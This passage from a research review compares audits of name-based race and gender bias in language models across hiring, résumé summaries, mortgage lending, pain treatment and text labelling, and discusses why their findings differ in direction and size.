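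Nghiem and colleagues repeated their runs in a study of nearly one million résumé summaries by four models. Each summary had three factual sentences and a final sentence on how well the applicant suited the job. Names hardly affected the averages. The largest difference in average length between groups was less than one token, and it was statistically significant only because the sample was so large.

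The final sentences occasionally changed a lot. In one case, Llama summarized the same experience on a chief executive's résumé as "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. The second phrase sounds more like something the applicant had actually done. The researchers measured the differences between two runs under the same name and set a threshold that only the largest 5 percent exceeded. In the three openly available models, changing the name produced differences above that threshold more often than rerunning the file did, but in GPT-4o-mini it did so about as often.

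The researchers then had two models rate applicants' suitability from 1 to 10, using the résumé, the whole summary written by Gemma or only the summary's final sentence. Each applicant appeared under eight names. The "changed decision" columns show how often an applicant's scores under two of those names would fall on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6.

| Material judged | Scores differ by 2 or more: GPT-4o-mini | Scores differ by 2 or more: Gemma | Changed decision: GPT-4o-mini | Changed decision: Gemma |
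|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Final sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

If *k* of the eight names reach the cut-off, the share of name pairs with different decisions is *k*(8 − *k*) ÷ 28. This share is zero when all eight names get the same decision and 57 percent when they split evenly, so almost all changed decisions come from applicants close to the cut-off.

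When the judges read the résumés, average scores differed significantly between the groups. When GPT-4o-mini read only the final sentences, there was no significant group difference, but swapping the name changed its decision more often. An auditor who compared only averages would have preferred the second setup, even though it treated individuals less consistently.

On average, scores based on the whole summaries were about as stable as scores based on the résumés, so the factual sentences seem to have limited the effect of variation in the final sentences, though not removed it. Among the tenth of applicants whose final sentences varied most, scores differed by 2 or more for 15.2 percent when the judges read the whole summary, compared with 7.2 percent when they read the résumés.

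The changed decisions in the table reflect both ordinary inconsistency and the effect of names. When a new name changed the wording of a final sentence by more than the threshold, rerunning the file under the same name did too in 72 to 88 percent of cases. Changing the name seems mostly to affect evaluations that were already unstable. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers run each file twice under the applicant's own name and send the unstable ones to a person, which doesn't require guessing anyone's race or gender.

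## What résumé audits of language models have found, and why their directions differ

Audits of language models have found advantages for White-associated names, advantages for Black-associated names, and no gap, sometimes in the same model. According to *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), a 2023 study by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude and Llama to match résumés to job categories. The answers depended on pregnancy status and political affiliation, but not on race or gender.

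Four other studies mostly found advantages for White-associated or men's names. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 and five other models for advice about a named person, including what salary to offer a new employee. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had models write emails telling applicants the outcome of their applications, and let the models choose the outcome. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, had GPT-3.5 score résumés for ten occupations. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers instead of answering questions. An employer can use one to shortlist the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job description's.

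Other studies found mixed or opposite results. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) asked two models to choose among candidates and suggest salaries. Gaebler and colleagues had eight models rate the Texas teaching applications. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) published a large experiment on résumé evaluation in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, summarised in their VoxDev article *AI in hiring*. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had twenty models choose between two people for promotions, mortgages, university places and similar benefits. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models about hiring, qualifications and pay. Their paper appeared in April, but the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

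| Study | Models | Names | Task | Favoured group and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude, Llama | At most 32 | Match a résumé to a job category | None |
| Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 and five others | 40 full names | Suggest a starting salary; other advice | White men most, Black women least; size depends on the prompt |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, three Llama 2 models | 300 first names | Write an acceptance or rejection email | 1.6 to 3.8 points between best and worst group; Hispanic men worst in three of five models |
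| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 32 full names | Score a résumé from 1 to 100 | White, by 0.8 to 1.1 points, under one of three prompts |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | 80 first names, one surname | Find the résumés closest to a job description | White in 85% of tests, men in 52% |
| Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | 320 first names | Choose one candidate; suggest a salary | White women when choosing; mostly men on salary, by up to 1.8% |
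| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 160 full names | Rate an application from 1 to 5 | Women and non-White applicants, slightly |
| An, Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and others | Black- and White-associated | Evaluate a résumé | Women; Black men at a disadvantage |
| Rozado | Twenty | 200 first names per gender or ethnic group | Choose one of two people | Women, 54.1% to 45.9%; no ethnic gap |
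| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven | 50 first names | Hire or not; rate; suggest pay | Women on hiring, by 14%; men on pay, by under 3% |
| Gao and colleagues | Fourteen | Lists from the two American field experiments | Yes or no to a phone screen | From White by 2.1 points to Black by 3.0 |

The "favoured group" in such a table can omit differences between models and between the groups compared. An, Acquaye and colleagues emphasised the contrast between White- and Hispanic-associated names, though researchers often cite them as evidence of a White advantage. Averaged across men and women, their published figures show that Mistral 7B and two of the Llama 2 models accepted Black-associated names more often than White-associated ones, by 0.8 to 1.0 points. The third Llama 2 model favoured White-associated names by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5 favoured them by 0.4 points, a difference well within chance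 for the number of emails it wrote.

Wilson and Caliskan's percentages are the shares of tests that produced a significant difference, so they don't show how large the differences were. White men's names were favored over Black men's names in every test that compared the two.

Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write résumés from a name alone. Stereotypes were more obvious in these résumés than in the scoring. The résumés it wrote for women had about 16 fewer months of experience than those for men. Fifteen of the 80 it wrote for Asian-associated names included education and work in Asia, although the researchers had told it the applicant was applying in the United States. None of those for White- or Black-associated names mentioned any foreign education or work.

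### The reversal in fourteen models

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released over three years, so their audit allows a comparison between generations. The table below gives each gap in percentage points, after the name of the group it favours. The brackets show the 95 percent interval, and a negative number there means the gap could favour the other group.

| Model | Release date | Said yes | Race gap | Gender gap |
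|---|---|---:|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | White 2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | Men 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | Black 0.35 (−0.02 to 0.73) | Women 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | Black 0.61 (0.35 to 0.87) | Women 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black 3.01 (2.51 to 3.50) | Women 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | Black 0.70 (0.44 to 0.94) | Women 0.41 |
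| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | Black 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.40) | Women 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | Black 0.37 (0.01 to 0.73) | Women 0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | Black 0.16 (−0.27 to 0.61) | Women 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | Black 1.04 (0.66 to 1.42) | Women 2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | Black 0.40 (0.07 to 0.75) | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | Black 1.04 (0.73 to 1.32) | Women 0.63 |
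| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | Black 0.14 (−0.21 to 0.48) | Men 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | Black 0.67 (0.47 to 0.87) | Women 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black 1.60 (1.29 to 1.91) | Women 0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured White-associated names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Seven later models favoured Black-associated names by a margin that remains significant after correction for fourteen tests. The other six showed either no significant gap or one that is no longer significant after the correction. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, although Gemma's result is also no longer significant after correction.

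Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between model generations. In their account, the 2023 model reproduced the preference for White-associated names in its training text, post-training pushed later models too far the other way, and the newest models are approaching neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from a 2.12-point preference for White-associated names to a 0.61-point preference for Black-associated names, and then to roughly zero.

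But the "before" side of the reversal comes entirely from GPT-3.5-turbo, and it isn't clear which version Gao and colleagues tested. OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name. Other audits specify version 0613 (June 2023), 1106 (November 2023) or 0125 (January 2024). Gao and colleagues give only the general name and a date of May 2023, which matches none of these. If the service they used supplied version 0125, their 2023 model was actually from 2024, and was the same one that Gaebler and colleagues found favoured non-White applicants. The table also repeats the paper's date of October 2024 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a year before Anthropic released it, so either the date or the model name is wrong.

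The later models don't move steadily towards neutrality either. GLM-5.1, the newest, has the second-largest advantage for Black-associated names, and the four models from 2026 favour those names by an average of 0.86 points, more than the 2025 models do.

Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and suggest that something in post-training shifts both. The correlation in their published figures is 0.31, but it drops to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the later models that favour Black-associated names more do not appear to favour women more. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap and almost no racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap.

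The results for GPT-oss-120b raise a different doubt. The model answered yes for 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests were supposed to use the same prompt and drew names from the same lists. Something other than the names must have changed its answers, and the change was far larger than any gap in the table.

### Model generation and post-training

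The best-supported explanations for why audits disagree are differences in the question asked and in the information given to the model. Changing either one while keeping everything else the same has reversed a result within a single model. Changing the names has also reversed results in embedding models. The evidence for an effect of model generation is weaker.

The table above isolates the effect of the model, since all fourteen models received the same names, files and prompt. But the models differ in size and developer as well as age. Llama 3.3 70B came out four months after Llama 3.1 8B and is almost nine times as large. Its advantage for Black-associated names was 0.16 points, compared with 3.01 for the smaller model. That difference could come from size, changes in training or both.

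In other audits, the direction of bias doesn't switch consistently between older and newer models. An, Acquaye and colleagues tested four versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which date from 2023, and three favoured Black-associated names over White-associated ones. GPT-4o, released in 2024, favoured White men in its advice to Salinas and colleagues, as did the older models. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) gave twelve model versions the same matching task. The estimated effect of being a woman was positive for some, negative for others and zero to four decimal places for at least half.

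In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the teaching study, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues hypothesize that post-training caused the slight advantages they found. Developers use post-training to correct biases, and they could easily overcorrect. The studies of Mistral's models are consistent with this hypothesis. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models made by further training Mistral 7B to match documents, and these strongly favoured White-associated names. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions showed no such preference when Gaebler and colleagues had it rate teachers. However, the two studies also used different tasks, files and names.

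None of these audits tested the same résumés on one model before and after post-training, which would be the direct test. Without that comparison, post-training is a plausible explanation with little evidence specifically for it.

### The question put to the model

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 two questions about the same 320 first names. When asked to pick one of eight equally qualified candidates, GPT-3.5 chose White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. But when asked for a salary, again given only the name and the job, both models usually offered White men the most. This was true in all nine occupations where GPT-3.5's offers differed significantly between groups, and in nine of ten for Llama 3. Whether an audit finds an advantage for women or for men can therefore depend on which question it asks.

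Gerszberg and colleagues found a similar split using 120 real résumés. The models they tested hired women more often than men and rated them as better qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women on average. The researchers asked each question separately, so the lower pay could not have been a reaction to a model's earlier answers about the same candidate.

How often models favour women may depend on whether being chosen is good or bad for the person. When both the name and an explicit label indicated gender, the models Rozado tested picked women 56.4 percent of the time for benefits such as promotions. For layoffs and evictions, they picked men 51.3 percent of the time, close to an even split. They would have picked women more often here too if they tended to name the woman whatever the question, and men much more often if they consistently favoured women. Rozado's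 other 2026 study, of CVs, found that a forced choice magnified a preference that was barely visible in separate ratings.

Smaller changes to the question have less predictable effects. Armstrong and colleagues used the same résumés and names with three prompts. GPT-3.5 scored White-associated names 0.91 points higher than Black-associated ones when asked for an overall rating. It showed no significant racial difference when asked how likely it was to interview or to hire the candidate. The researchers didn't test the difference between the prompts, so these results don't prove that the prompts had different effects.

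Gerszberg and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. In GPT-3.5, this made the gender difference in hiring much clearer, lowering the p-value from 0.012 to less than 10⁻²⁰. Instructions like this could therefore create or strengthen a gap that an auditor might attribute to post-training. But when Gaebler and colleagues told the same version of GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, their results hardly changed. Four rewordings of the prompt also made little difference.

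### The names

Wilson and Caliskan reversed their main result by changing the White-associated names. They first chose names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black-associated names, to reflect the difference in population. They then switched to White-associated names that were about as common as the Black-associated ones, using the same résumés and models.

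| White-associated names used | Tests favouring White-associated names | Tests favouring Black-associated names |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 5.5 times as common | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| About equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |

The comparison shows that an auditor's choice of White-associated names can determine the direction of the result. Frequency may explain the change, but the comparison can't establish that because the new names also differ in other ways. The more common set includes John, Joe, May and Hope, while the equally common set includes Wilbert, Bennie, Virginia and Aileen. Several of the replacements sound old-fashioned.

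Different name lists can't explain all the disagreements. Salinas and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both drew on Bertrand and Mullainathan's names, but mostly found effects in opposite directions. In their 2026 work on résumé summaries, Nghiem and colleagues reused the 2024 study's pool of 320 first names and added surnames. The strong preference for White women's names didn't reappear, and average differences between groups were tiny. The models and the task had also changed, but reusing the names was not enough to reproduce the preference.

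The lists also differ in how clearly they signal race. Rozado used the 200 most common names for each ethnic group, so many of them probably signaled ethnicity only weakly. With names alone, the models chose each group about equally often. When the file also stated the person's ethnicity, they chose White candidates slightly less often. The null result for names may therefore reflect a weak signal, although even the stated ethnicity had an extremely small effect.

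### How much the model knows about the candidate

In a study by An, Acquaye and colleagues, a single sentence about qualifications reversed a gap in acceptance rates. The table gives the acceptance rates in emails written by Llama 2 13B for the same names and jobs.

| What the prompt said about the candidate | White men | Black women | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% | 34.8% | Black women 4.2 |
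| Highly qualified | 61.8% | 61.0% | White men 0.8 |
| Somewhat qualified | 37.1% | 33.1% | White men 4.0 |
| Not qualified | 3.2% | 3.0% | White men 0.2 |

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also favoured Black women when the prompt said nothing about qualifications and White men when it said "somewhat qualified", though usually by smaller margins. With about 31,500 emails per group in each row, chance is unlikely to explain an eight-point swing. Peculiarities of the names are also an unlikely explanation, because they should have affected all four rows. The authors suggest, without direct evidence, that the models may have learned from a real difference in confidence, since partly qualified women are less likely than partly qualified men to apply for jobs.

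Adding biographies to the names changed the salary results of Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues. White men usually got the highest offers when the models saw only a name. With a biography, both models offered Black men more than White men in 16 of 28 occupations, and less in only one or two. Most of these differences were below 2 percent. The test with biographies was much larger and could detect smaller differences, but its size doesn't explain why the direction changed.

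Extra information can reduce bias or introduce it. Salinas and colleagues asked a model how much to offer for a used car, and it suggested less when the seller had a Black-associated name. Adding the car's make, model and year reduced the difference, and adding an estimated market value practically eliminated it. For a house, adding a description created a racial gap. In some answers, the model's stated reason for the gap was an assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

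When a model is given a number close to the answer, such as a market price or a previous salary, the name seems to have little effect. The scoring formula in the Chilean surname study may also have limited the name's influence. Other information is more open to interpretation, and the model can interpret it differently for different names.

When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the models favoured White-associated names in 63 percent of tests, down from 85, and Black-associated names in 33 percent, up from 9. But in two other studies, changing the content made little difference. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and non-White teachers when Gaebler and colleagues removed the interview transcripts and left only the résumé. In Wang and colleagues' study, which used gender labels instead of names, the gender bias of eight of the ten models didn't vary with the résumé's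 content.

Audits differ widely in the information they give the model, which matters when comparing them. Gaebler and colleagues gave the model a job description, a real résumé and interview answers. Gao and colleagues gave it an artificial profile and only the employer, job title, location and date of the posting. Both setups reasonably imitate some part of hiring, but the model has to infer much more in the second.

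### Chance

Random variation explains some of the disagreement, mostly among the smaller studies. Armstrong and colleagues compared White-associated names with those of three other groups under three prompts, making nine comparisons. Only the difference between White- and Black-associated names under the rating prompt (p = 0.004) remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. Their analysis allowed for variation between names, and they chose names that people perceive as similar in class. But with four names per race and gender, one unusual name could still change the results a lot.

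The audit compared so many pairs that chance variation between files can't explain GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap or Llama 3.1 8B's gap in the other direction. The particular names could still have had an effect. All thirteen later models in the audit had a racial gap that at least leaned towards Black-associated names. If the results were independent, the odds of all thirteen leaning that way by luck would be 1 in 8,192. But the audit gave the models the same names and files, and they probably learned from much of the same text. If one list of names suggests older people than the other, for example, that could make all the gaps lean the same way.

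Two audits of the same version of GPT-3.5 also disagreed, so the model's generation can't explain the difference. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes one that found extensive gender and racial bias and another, by Veldanda's team, that found neither. Salinas and colleagues suspect that the yes-or-no answers in the Veldanda audit were too coarse to reveal a small bias. Gao and colleagues object that its candidates had different résumés, which made the effect of race hard to isolate.

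### Whether the 2026 results conflict

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in hiring, lending or medical triage. In the same year, Gao and colleagues found significant advantages for Black-associated names in half the models they tested. The results are compatible because most of those advantages were between 0.6 and 1.6 points, too small for Vohra and Ravikiran's audit to detect reliably.

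A rough calculation suggests that Vohra and Ravikiran's audit was too small to reliably detect a gap of 1.04 points, the size Gao and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-397B. Vohra and Ravikiran combined 12 hiring profiles with 40 names. If the names were divided equally among four racial groups, each model saw 120 different files with Black-associated names, for a total of 600 across all five models. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Qwen gave different answers to 5.6 percent of pairs. At that rate, 600 pairs would give a standard error of nearly one point, and Vohra and Ravikiran's audit would have a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 2.7 points or more.

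Vohra and Ravikiran's most precise test, the enlarged hiring ranking, limited any difference between Black- and White-associated names to 0.052 positions, or about 0.05 standard deviations in a list of four. Qwen's 1.04-point gap, at a yes rate of 49 percent, corresponds to roughly 0.03 standard deviations, so it would fit within that limit. Llama 3.1 8B's 3.01-point gap would exceed it, but their audit didn't include that model. Their hiring ratings also slightly favored Black-associated names, as did the gaps in the other audit.

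The studies also tested different models. Vohra and Ravikiran tested mostly large, recent ones, while Gao and colleagues included many smaller and cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap in the largest models could be zero or about a point. An auditor would need about 4,400 pairs per model to have a good chance of detecting a one-point gap at Qwen's rate of disagreement.

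## Loan, medical and text-labelling audits

A gap between groups is fairly easy to interpret in a hiring audit, because a yes is good for the candidate and race should have no bearing on it. Gaps are harder to interpret in other audits, because lenders set a loan's price as well as approving or denying it, a stronger painkiller isn't always better treatment, and some text labels are neither good nor bad for the writer. Many auditors in these fields also state a person's race in the file, and a model may respond differently to a stated race than to a name.

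In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, an early comparison of the two methods, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used 70 decision scenarios and either stated each person's race and gender or conveyed them through a name. The paper is now often cited for finding that models favoured people explicitly identified as non-White or non-male, for example in Chupilkin's (2026) *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*.

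### Lending

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (May 2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022. They gave each one three different credit scores and listed the applicant as either Black or White. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended a loan decision and an interest rate for all 6,000 versions.

In separate tests, the files had no racial label. Some instead had a name that more than 80 percent of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as White, and others listed the city with the largest or smallest share of Black residents in the applicant's state.

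| Signal of race in the file | Approval rate, Black compared with White | Interest rate, Black compared with White |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

The much smaller gap with names is hard to explain by weak recognition alone. If the model inferred race from names only as accurately as the survey respondents did, it would have classified at least 80 percent of the people with Black-associated names as Black, and at most 20 percent of those with White-associated names. A penalty of 8.5 points for each person classified as Black would then have produced a gap of at least 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.1 points.

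Newer models, at least, are good at this kind of inference. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) compared models' guesses with the race American voters reported, and the guesses were right up to 84.7 percent of the time. A likelier explanation for the small gap is that the label itself matters. In the stated version, the applicant's race appears in the same list as income and credit score, which may suggest that the lender wants it considered.

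Bowen and colleagues also stated race to seven other models, and all eight gave Black applicants higher interest rates. These included the smaller Llama 3 model, which had no approval gap because it approved every application. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap rose from 8.5 points to 13.3 for applicants with a credit score one standard deviation below average. The higher interest rate it gave Black applicants with such scores would cost each of them about $35,700 over the life of an average mortgage. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap from 0.35 points to 0.14.

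Audits from 2026 mostly found no disadvantage for Black applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications in which only the names signalled race. The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the White-associated name.

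The usual formula for paired answers gives a 95 percent interval for the gap from about 0.7 points in favour of White-associated names to 0.5 points in favour of Black-associated ones. For the names tested, that excludes a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3 points. Tripathy and Buckmann also compared how strongly the model leaned towards approving or denying each application, a finer measure than approval alone, and again found no significant difference. Two other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, gave similar results. However, none of the three was asked to set an interest rate, where the earlier gap had been most consistent. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no detectable effect of names in lending.

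The racial gap reversed direction when auditors stated applicants' race. Chupilkin had 18 models rate an application for a $10,000 consumer loan from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than White applicants on average, with an interval from 0.31 to 1.58. Fourteen of the models rated Black applicants higher, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower. For comparison, a university degree added 1.54 points.

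All 5,760 of those loan ratings used the same financial details, including a credit score of 680, so they can't show whether the gap would change for a riskier borrower, as it did in the mortgage study. The reversal could reflect newer models, but the loan and the answer format also changed.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured minority loan applicants when the file stated their ethnicity. One example file describes a janitor called Andre Thompson as Caucasian, although Deming and colleagues used Andre as a name for Black applicants. To avoid such clashes, an auditor who states race should leave out the name or choose one that fits.

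A lending audit has to hold constant the applicant's income, debts, credit score and savings, the size of the loan and the value of any property. These details limit assumptions about social class but don't rule them out. Perceived origin is probably the most serious confound, because a file can describe someone's finances in full but omit their citizenship and the source of their money.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process mortgage applications, shows how strongly a name can suggest foreign origin. The researchers added a deposit from a named person to a bank statement and asked seven models which deposits could have come from abroad. The models picked out the added deposit 15.7 percent of the time when the sender had an English name and 74.0 percent when the sender had a non-English one. For Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts, the figure was 92.4 percent.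 It fell to 52.9 percent when the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters, so the script accounted for much of the effect.

A sender's name is at least weak evidence about where a deposit came from, so some of this difference is reasonable. But many people with Arabic or Chinese names bank in the United States, and a wrong flag could lead to extra checks for the borrower. An audit that compares White-associated names with Hispanic- or Asian-associated ones should therefore state citizenship and the source of any large deposit in every file.

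### Medicine

Pain has no objective marker, so a clinician has to interpret what a patient says and does. In the United States, minority patients get less treatment for pain than White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models repeat this pattern.

In the first study, four openly available models assessed six short medical cases, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The file either stated the patient's race and gender or gave only a name and an age. Each group had two names, such as Greg Baker and Todd Walsh for White men and Lakisha Washington and Tamika Jefferson for Black women. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller, from none to a strong opioid.

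The second study covered 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some ran under several settings, such as with step-by-step reasoning on or off, giving 24 configurations. Seventeen of those configurations also assessed 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. For these cases, the study used ten names per group and tested whether the models would offer an opioid and at which of two doses.

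None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons with White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. On the clinician's 50 cases, 237 of the 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise, and nine of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid failed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points. The first study had only six cases, too few to exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

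Six differences passed a less strict correction, applied within each configuration. All six came from files that stated race, and in each the model rated Black patients' pain higher or offered them an opioid more often. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men. No difference passed that correction when only a name signalled race.

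Some of the tests had little chance of finding a gap. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they could hardly offer it more often to anyone else. In a pilot version, the cases quoted the patient's own pain score, and the models mostly copied it. A copied score can't reveal a bias, so Young and Matthews removed it for the main tests.

Using two names per group prevented a false finding in the first study. When the file gave only names, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a small bias against White men.

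Recommendations varied far more with the choice of model than with the patient's identity. Given the same 50 cases about White men with race stated, one model recommended the high dose 6 percent of the time and another 93 percent. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

Either of those doses could be the favourable outcome, because opioids relieve severe pain but can also cause addiction and dangerous side effects. The clinician chose to offer the low dose in all 50 cases, so these cases can't show whether a model gives some patients opioids they shouldn't have. Other measures are ambiguous too. Young and Matthews cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients, which could mean that the models expected them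 to get more care or to be sicker.

A changed recommendation can also be correct. Sudden abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, which a doctor doesn't have to consider in a man. Older patients often need lower doses of opioids. Sickle cell disease is more common among people of African ancestry, so unexplained bone pain might justify testing for it sooner. A model that ignored these facts would treat every name alike but give worse care. In hiring, the right gap between racial groups is zero, but in medicine an auditor may need a clinician to determine the right difference for each case.

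Even where such a fact is relevant, a name is a poor guide to it. A name can suggest a patient's sex, but not whether she could be pregnant. It gives only a rough idea of age, which a medical record states exactly. Ancestry is even harder to infer, because self-identified race is only a loose guide to which genes a person carries, and even the most accurate model in Dasanaike's test misjudged self-identified race for about 15 people in 100. A model that suggested a sickle cell test for Jamal but not for Anthony could easily miss a Black patient who needed one.

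A medical audit should therefore state the patient's age, sex, symptoms, relevant history and, where possible, diagnosis. If the recommendation still changes with the name, the auditor has much less reason to suspect a legitimate medical cause. One of the six cases in the first study was a patient with known sickle cell disease, so race gave no further information about the diagnosis. Leaving that case out didn't change any of the conclusions.

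For opioids, the patient's history should include any drug misuse, but only the kidney stone case mentioned it. In the other cases, a model might infer from a name that sounds poor that the patient is more likely to misuse the drug. This makes social class the most serious confound here, provided the file states the patient's age.

### Text labelling

Researchers often use language models to label large collections of text, for example by marking which messages are angry. Törnberg tested whether the writer's name affects the labels. He inserted his 200 names from five ethnic groups into 211 short self-introductions. Nineteen models then answered yes or no to 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. The table shows how far each group's rate of yes answers was above or below the rate for White-associated names, in percentage points averaged over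 the 19 models.

| Label | Arab | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hireable | +7.6 | +3.0 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
| Creative | +0.6 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Poor | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Dominant | −1.7 | −2.7 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-disciplined | −2.6 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −2.8 |

All 19 models rated people with Arab- and Black-associated names as more hireable. Many recent hiring audits have also found an advantage for Black-associated names. But 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black-associated names as less self-disciplined. Asian-associated names raised ratings of intelligence by 4.3 points but lowered ratings of confidence by 3.6 and leadership by 3.2.

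Most of these gaps are too small to establish for any single model. Of 2,964 combinations of model, label and group, 116 showed a significant difference after correction. If the pairs were divided evenly, each combination had about 750, too few to reliably detect a gap of about a point. For instance, eighteen models rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive, but the difference was significant in only one. Törnberg puts more weight on how many models agree. Such agreement is reasonable evidence of a shared tendency, but it could also come from a peculiarity of the name lists, as with the fourteen hiring models.

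For a researcher, the favourable outcome is an accurate label, whether or not it flatters the writer. The text has to stay exactly the same, including its grammar and dialect, so that any difference between names is an error in measuring the text. However, the introductions contained very little evidence for most of the labels. One reads, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The prompt told models to say yes if a description was more likely than not to be true, so they had to guess, and the name was one of the few clues. The gaps between names might be smaller in texts that contain evidence about the trait.

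Perceived age is probably the most serious confound, because the model has little information besides the name. The list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which sound much older than Shaniqua or Tamika, and a model may expect an older woman to have different habits and ambitions. A separate problem is that the list of Arab names includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh, which the labelling models may not have taken for Arab names.

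Even small gaps can mislead a researcher who labels thousands of texts. If people with Black- and White-associated names wrote identical introductions, and a researcher used these models to compare their self-discipline, the labels would differ by about 6 points. Collecting more texts would make that false difference look more certain. Replacing the names with a placeholder before labelling would prevent this, provided the text doesn't reveal the writer's background in other ways.

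## Taste-based and statistical discrimination as explanations of name effects

An audit can show that swapping a name changes a decision without showing why. Economists who study human employers usually choose between two explanations. In taste-based discrimination, employers treat a group worse because they dislike dealing with its members. In statistical discrimination, they use group membership to estimate something they can't observe, such as how well an applicant will do the job. More information about each applicant should improve those estimates, but it won't remove employers' dislike of a group, so the two kinds of discrimination need different remedies.

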